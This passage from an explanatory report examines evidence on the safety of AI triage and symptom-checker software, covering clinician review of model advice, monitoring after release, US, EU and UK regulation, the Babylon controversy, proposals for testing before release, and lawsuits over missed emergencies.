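Repeated false alarms can also lead people to ignore warnings. Clinicians override many of the medication alerts they receive, and patients may behave similarly. If they do, a more cautious program can send fewer ill people to hospital. Suppose that 60% of users follow emergency advice from a program with 90% sensitivity, so that 162 of the 300 ill people go to hospital. If the program's sensitivity rises to 98%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of users who follow its advice from 60% to 50%, only 147 will go.

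### Do people follow the advice?

Few Symptomate users who answered a survey intended to follow emergency advice. Marecka and colleagues report what they planned to do after the program had given its recommendation:

| Recommendation | Chatbot users who planned to follow it | Questionnaire users who planned to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
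| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The emergency figures may be too low, because people who had just left for the hospital probably did not fill in a survey, and those who planned to drive there instead of calling an ambulance may have counted as not following the advice. As in Infermedica's earlier study, most users were young and no clinician checked the recommendations, so some people were probably right to stay at home.

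The chatbot's higher figures do not show that it is more persuasive, because users chose which version to use, and 31.2% of those who finished the chatbot interview answered the survey, compared with 5.9% for the questionnaire. The study also comes from the company that makes both versions. Still, if only a quarter of users follow emergency advice, doubling that share would get far more ill people to hospital than raising sensitivity from 90% to 95%.

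### Does a clinician catch the errors?

Clinicians who see a model's advice before it affects the patient catch some of its errors but follow many others. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The clinicians, most of whom were not doctors, could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes. A panel of doctors later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), with major safety concerns in 37 of them. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 consultations and partly in 42, together 58% of the 115. The model had left out a critical diagnosis in 37 of the 115.

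Follow-up found that none of the 67 patients was harmed as a result. This is encouraging, but with so few patients, the true harm rate could still be about 4%.

The 58% probably overstates how often the model misled clinicians. The researchers re-examined the major cases and found that many were matters of judgement and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In those cases, the clinician may simply have kept to the original plan. Clinicians also ignored good advice. The panel found safety problems in the original notes of 547 consultations, and the model's advice led clinicians to fix them, fully or partly, in only 118 (22%).

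In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial of a newer version at the same clinics, with 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. For about half the clinicians, the software checked every note automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence about must-not-miss diagnoses because it was too small to detect rare harms and excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral.

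In the trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases, so clinicians probably left a lot of sound advice unused.

More highly trained doctors also often left out useful actions that an AI had suggested. In the randomised study published with the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American doctors six written cases each, two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's own. Some omissions may have been reasonable, because the scoring rewards very complete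 plans and the cases were mostly not urgent.

Clinician review is therefore likely to help most when the clinician can learn something the software doesn't know, as the nurse did by asking about 2015. A clinician who only reads the same text and approves the answer is a much weaker safeguard.

### Prompts, reference tools and second opinions

Developers can also try to reduce omissions by changing how the model works, but few studies measure the effect on over-triage. In the NOHARM tests, a prompt that asked for complete advice improved general language models but worsened clinical tools that search medical references. The makers of those tools had probably already given them suitable instructions. In CARE-Bench, a short safety prompt improved the scores of 10 of the 11 models, but the prompted models often recommended care before they had the facts to justify it, which can cause over-triage.

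Structured interviews raised top-five accuracy in Google's SymptomAI study, but that measure does not count needless hospital visits.

Looking up references has better support. The four clinical search tools made the fewest severe errors in NOHARM, although the benchmark's scoring mostly leaves out the burden of needless referrals. In Wong's Hong Kong study, the lookup step more than halved over-triage and lowered the weighted harm score. This is the best evidence that a safeguard can reduce false alarms without just trading them for more misses, though it comes from one hospital.

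The best model in a group can outperform the group working together. Wu and colleagues found that the benefit of collaboration depended on a strong final reviewer, and that models from different companies did better together than one model reviewing itself. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) tested councils of four models on eye diseases. The council of leading models gave a complete list of diagnoses in 55% of cases, against an average of 47.5% for its members, but one member, GPT-5.2 Pro, achieved 72% alone. Omissions alone accounted for 60% of the harmful answers from councils and 45% of those from single models, so discussion seems better at removing bad advice than at correcting omissions.

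A model that checks for omissions can miss most of them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), one checking method caught 46.9% of the facts removed from clinical notes in an exploratory test, but only 22.9% in a larger test on new notes. It also wrongly flagged 8.5% of the complete notes. Other methods may do better, but a second model's approval is not good evidence that an answer is complete.

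### Monitoring after release

The developer should log every recommendation with the user's answers, the estimated probabilities, the rules that applied and the software version. For the 44-year-old woman, the log would include a total of 0.95, the nurse's call and the advice to stay at home. If the hospital reports her embolism to the developer, the case counts as a miss, even though the safety-netting worked.

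Someone should then review every known miss to find the step that failed. Noora Health traces each error to the translation, the extracted symptoms, the patient's circumstances or the rules. Clinicians correct the rules, and engineers help fix the extraction. A miss can also happen without a software error. If the woman's 0.9% was accurate, about nine in every 1,000 similar users will have an embolism, and only a lower threshold would catch them. If 30 in 1,000 turn out to have one, the estimate was too low.

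Reports from staff are useful but incomplete. Noora Health's nurses marked 17.8% of the alarms as unnecessary, whereas 38% of alarms were wrong in the test that its clinicians labelled. The test messages may have been harder, but Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes. The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but such mistakes could affect that finding too.

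Known misses make good test cases for the next version. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, built their test cases from telephone triage errors reported to Sweden's health inspectorate. Seven doctors played the patients and entered the symptoms into a rule-based symptom checker. A developer could run a similar set after each model update and withhold any version that repeats an old mistake. The test should also include cases the developers have never seen, because it is easy to tune software to a known list.

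Before release, the developer needs to write a rule for withdrawing the software. Some failures should trigger withdrawal immediately, such as telling a user who reports chest pain and fainting to rest at home. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* applies the same principle to scoring by not letting good marks elsewhere cancel a confirmed breach of a critical safety requirement.

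Other misses have to be judged by how many occur. Suppose a developer promises to miss no more than 2% of embolisms and agrees to withdraw the chest-pain advice if the software misses nine or more of the next 200 embolisms. Software with a true miss rate of 2% would reach that limit by chance only about 2% of the time, while software with a true miss rate of 6% would reach it about 85% of the time.

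People with no stake in the product should apply the rule. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. The developer also needs a fallback, such as the previous version or a nurse phone line, because users with chest pain would otherwise have only their own judgement.

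## Who is responsible for showing that triage software is safe?

Developers are mainly responsible for showing that triage software is safe, but the law often does not require them to do so before release. In the United States, a general chatbot can advise people with chest pain without passing any official test. The European Union requires an outside review of most software sold for diagnosis, and the United Kingdom has mostly let developers certify their own symptom checkers. None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for any disease.

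### When is a chatbot a medical device?

In all three places, a program is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Two products built on the same language model can therefore have different legal statuses, depending on what their makers say and do.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer does not settle whether the product is legally a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider a product's design and what its maker knows about how people actually use it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health.

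Martin and Peile are right that a disclaimer does not settle a product's intended use. They also argue that symptom-checking is an intended use if the product lacks safeguards against it. This is easier to dispute, because a company can foresee a use without promoting it. Finally, they want the FDA to be required to act, but the agency has wide discretion over which products it pursues.

European and British regulators look at the maker's labels, instructions and advertising to decide whether software is a medical device. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, does not accept a general disclaimer if the maker makes medical claims elsewhere. A chatbot whose maker never promotes it for medical use can still fall outside the device rules, even if millions of people ask it about chest pain.

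### United States: a device in law, but rarely regulated

In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software from the device rules if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional, and must let that professional check the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients fails the third condition, so the FDA considers it a device.

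However, the FDA chooses not to regulate some software that may count as a medical device, because it considers the risk low. Its list of such software includes programs that turn a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Most symptom checkers fit these descriptions, so for now their makers do not need FDA clearance, though the FDA could change this policy.

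A hospital program that reads ECG reports and blood results to flag possible heart attacks is a device that the FDA intends to oversee, partly because a doctor in a hurry may not have time to check it. But a questionnaire that advises someone having a heart attack to rest at home may escape oversight, even though no doctor will check its advice.

The general wellness exemption is a poor fit for triage software. It covers software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) applies only to low-risk products. A sleep tracker can qualify, but software that advises whether chest pain needs an ambulance deals with disease.

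General chatbots have had even less attention. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). Critics dispute that a chatbot is only providing information when it tells a particular user to stay at home.

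The FDA has since consulted on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In 2024 its digital health advisory committee discussed devices that use generative AI. In 2025 it discussed digital mental health devices, and experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. By autumn 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

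On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is explicitly neither policy nor draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments. The discussion paper covers medical devices, so its ideas would apply to consumer chatbots only if the FDA began to treat those chatbots as devices.

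### European Union: two sets of rules and two dates

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all of these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must review the maker's evidence before the software can be sold. Some older products remain on sale under transitional rules that run until the end of 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rules for classifying software.

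The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. A system can be high-risk because of what it does or because it is part of a regulated product, and the 2026 amendment set a different date for each:

- The Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Their duties start on 2 December 2027.
- AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device needing a notified body's review has until 2 August 2028.

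A system that prioritises patients in an emergency department therefore has to comply by the earlier date, even if it is also a medical device. It is less clear whether a home symptom checker counts as an emergency triage system. If it does not, but is a medical device in class IIa or higher, the later date applies. A general chatbot is in neither group unless its developer intends it for triage or diagnosis, so most consumer chatbots will not be subject to these duties. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them.

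### United Kingdom: mostly self-certified

*Appendix 1* of the MHRA's software guidance covers symptom checkers, including AI chatbots. The MHRA says that software may be a device if it picks out some of the conditions that match a user's symptoms or indicates how likely a match is. It also describes outputs such as red flags and advice on whether to see a GP or go to an emergency department.

Medical devices have faced less scrutiny in the UK than in the EU. Britain's device regulations date from 2002, and most symptom checkers have fallen into class I, the lowest risk class. The maker of a class I device declares that the device meets the requirements and registers it, with no outside review. The government said in 2022 that it planned to move more software into higher classes.

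Health software used by the National Health Service in England also has to meet two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. A hazard log for a chest-pain chatbot should include "fails to ask about an earlier clot", with the steps taken to prevent it. The standards do not cover a chatbot that people use at home without involvement from the health service.

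### The Babylon controversy

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a symptom-checking chatbot that it had registered as a class I device. David Watkins, a cancer specialist, began posting examples of its errors on Twitter in 2017 under a pseudonym. In 2019 he described two smokers of about 60, a man and a woman, who both reported sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot raised the possibility of a heart attack for the man but suggested a panic attack or depression for the woman.

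Babylon corrected some errors, but after Watkins criticised its chatbot in public, the company called Watkins a "troll" in February 2020. It said Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and complained about fewer than 100 results, and that its own clinicians had confirmed 20 of those as errors. Watkins put the number of complete tests below 1,000.

The company judged its own mistakes and counted 20 in 2,400 tests, an error rate of 0.8%. The miss rate, meaning the share of emergencies the software missed, can't be calculated from this because nobody published how many of the tests described emergencies. If 100 of them had, and all 20 errors had been misses, the miss rate would have been 20%.

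In December 2020 the MHRA wrote to Watkins that his concerns were valid and that it shared them. The chatbot stayed on the market, and Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons. Watkins, a doctor working unpaid, had found errors that neither the company nor the regulator had caught before release, and there was no agreed standard for how many errors were too many.

### No regime sets a maximum miss rate

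| | Symptom checker for the public | General chatbot not promoted for medical use | Maximum miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules for common types | No FDA review | None |
| European Union | Normally needs a notified body's review | Usually outside the device rules | None |
| United Kingdom | Usually self-certified | Usually outside the device rules | None |

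European and British makers must show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but they propose their own limits for each risk. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy, but a provider could try to meet this requirement by reporting an average that hides missed emergencies.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as DHInsights reports in *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). That would be a low standard for blood clots, because clinicians miss about a fifth of them, but a high one for heart attacks, which they rarely miss when they have an ECG and blood test results. A regulator would do better to limit missed diagnoses separately for each disease, based on how much harm a delay does and how many false alarms hospitals can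 handle.

### Should developers have to test emergencies before release?

The ChatGPT Health study prompted calls for testing before release, and the FDA's paper describes one way to do it. The first part would resemble an exam and would test, among other things, whether the program recognises danger and escalates it. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), developers would choose the cases, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The second part would check the program in realistic conditions, for example by running it silently beside clinicians. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* notes that the FDA would assess the finished product rather than only the underlying model. This matters because instructions, fixed questions and safety rules can all change what a model advises.

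The case for testing is that users cannot protect themselves from this kind of error. A person with a blood clot who is told to rest has no way of knowing that the advice is wrong. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Health care providers have an interest in making developers responsible, but the proposal is sensible for testing before release, because a hospital can check how a tool performs on its own patients but cannot retrain the model.

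Opponents argue that testing would delay useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could slow patients' access, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead. It accepts that risk should depend on how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. By that standard, triage without a clinician is among the riskiest uses. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) makes a broader case for consumer choice and lower costs, and quotes an estimate that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in American health spending. That estimate covers AI throughout health care, so it is weak evidence about triage chatbots.

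Delay does harm only if the tool helps people on balance. Suppose that, among people with dangerous conditions, a chatbot each month sends 30 to hospital who would have stayed at home and keeps ten at home who would have gone. A six-month delay would then deprive a net 120 people of prompt care. If the numbers were reversed, the delay would protect a net 120 people. Nobody has published these numbers for a current chatbot. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one, so delaying those older models would probably have done little harm.

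A basic test need not take long. Suppose a developer needs 299 written cases for each of six dangerous diseases, or 1,794 in total. If one clinician takes 20 minutes to write each case and three others take five minutes each to check it, the work takes about 1,050 hours, or a little over four weeks for a team of six. An independent body could write the cases once, keep them secret and use them to test every product. Small developers would then not have to pay for their own cases, and no developer could tune its software to the answers.

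A stronger objection is that models change quickly, so a clinical study that takes months may describe a version that no longer exists. Many developers also build on another company's model and may not know exactly what has changed. The FDA has suggested that model makers could voluntarily file confidential technical information with the agency. This would help the FDA, but it would not show whether the new version misses more embolisms. Rerunning the secret cases after each update would be a more direct check.

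The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For triage, stronger monitoring would not be enough by itself, because a person wrongly told to stay at home may never appear in the developer's data. Accepting more uncertainty would be reasonable only if the product had passed a test on emergencies and the developer could link its advice to hospital and death records.

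### Lawsuits after a miss

At least one lawsuit concerns a must-not-miss diagnosis. In July 2026 Scott Winters, from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed emergency treatment for a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

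These are allegations, and the news reports do not establish what ChatGPT was told or whether its advice was unreasonable. A plaintiff in such a case generally has to prove that the advice or the product was at fault, that they would otherwise have sought care sooner, and that earlier care would have prevented some of the harm. It may be hard to prove that they would have sought care sooner, since many people with dangerous symptoms plan to wait anyway. But a chat log records the exact words and times, which is better evidence than a patient's memory of a phone call.

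Two other recent suits against OpenAI allege harmful advice about medicines rather than missed emergencies. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped choose medications and doses before he had a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). In the other suit, over a woman's death, her family says she stopped taking her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's advice, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*.

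Claims may become easier in the European Union under its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and this can include a general chatbot that is not a medical device. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either too hard to prove.

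### Who hears about a miss?

Lawsuits reveal only the misses that someone recognises and can afford to pursue, so regulators also rely on incident reports. American makers of regulated devices usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. But the FDA does not enforce device requirements for the symptom checkers on its list, and it does not treat general chatbots as devices. Users and doctors can voluntarily report problems to the agency.

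In the EU, makers of medical devices must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. Britain adopted similar deadlines in June 2025. Indirect harm counts, which is essential for triage software because it harms patients by delaying treatment, for example for a blood clot.

A report still depends on someone connecting the injury with the software's advice. An emergency doctor who finds an embolism has little reason to ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot three days earlier. Hospitals could ask patients with a late diagnosis about this when taking their history, and send the answers to the regulator whether or not the chatbot is legally a medical device.
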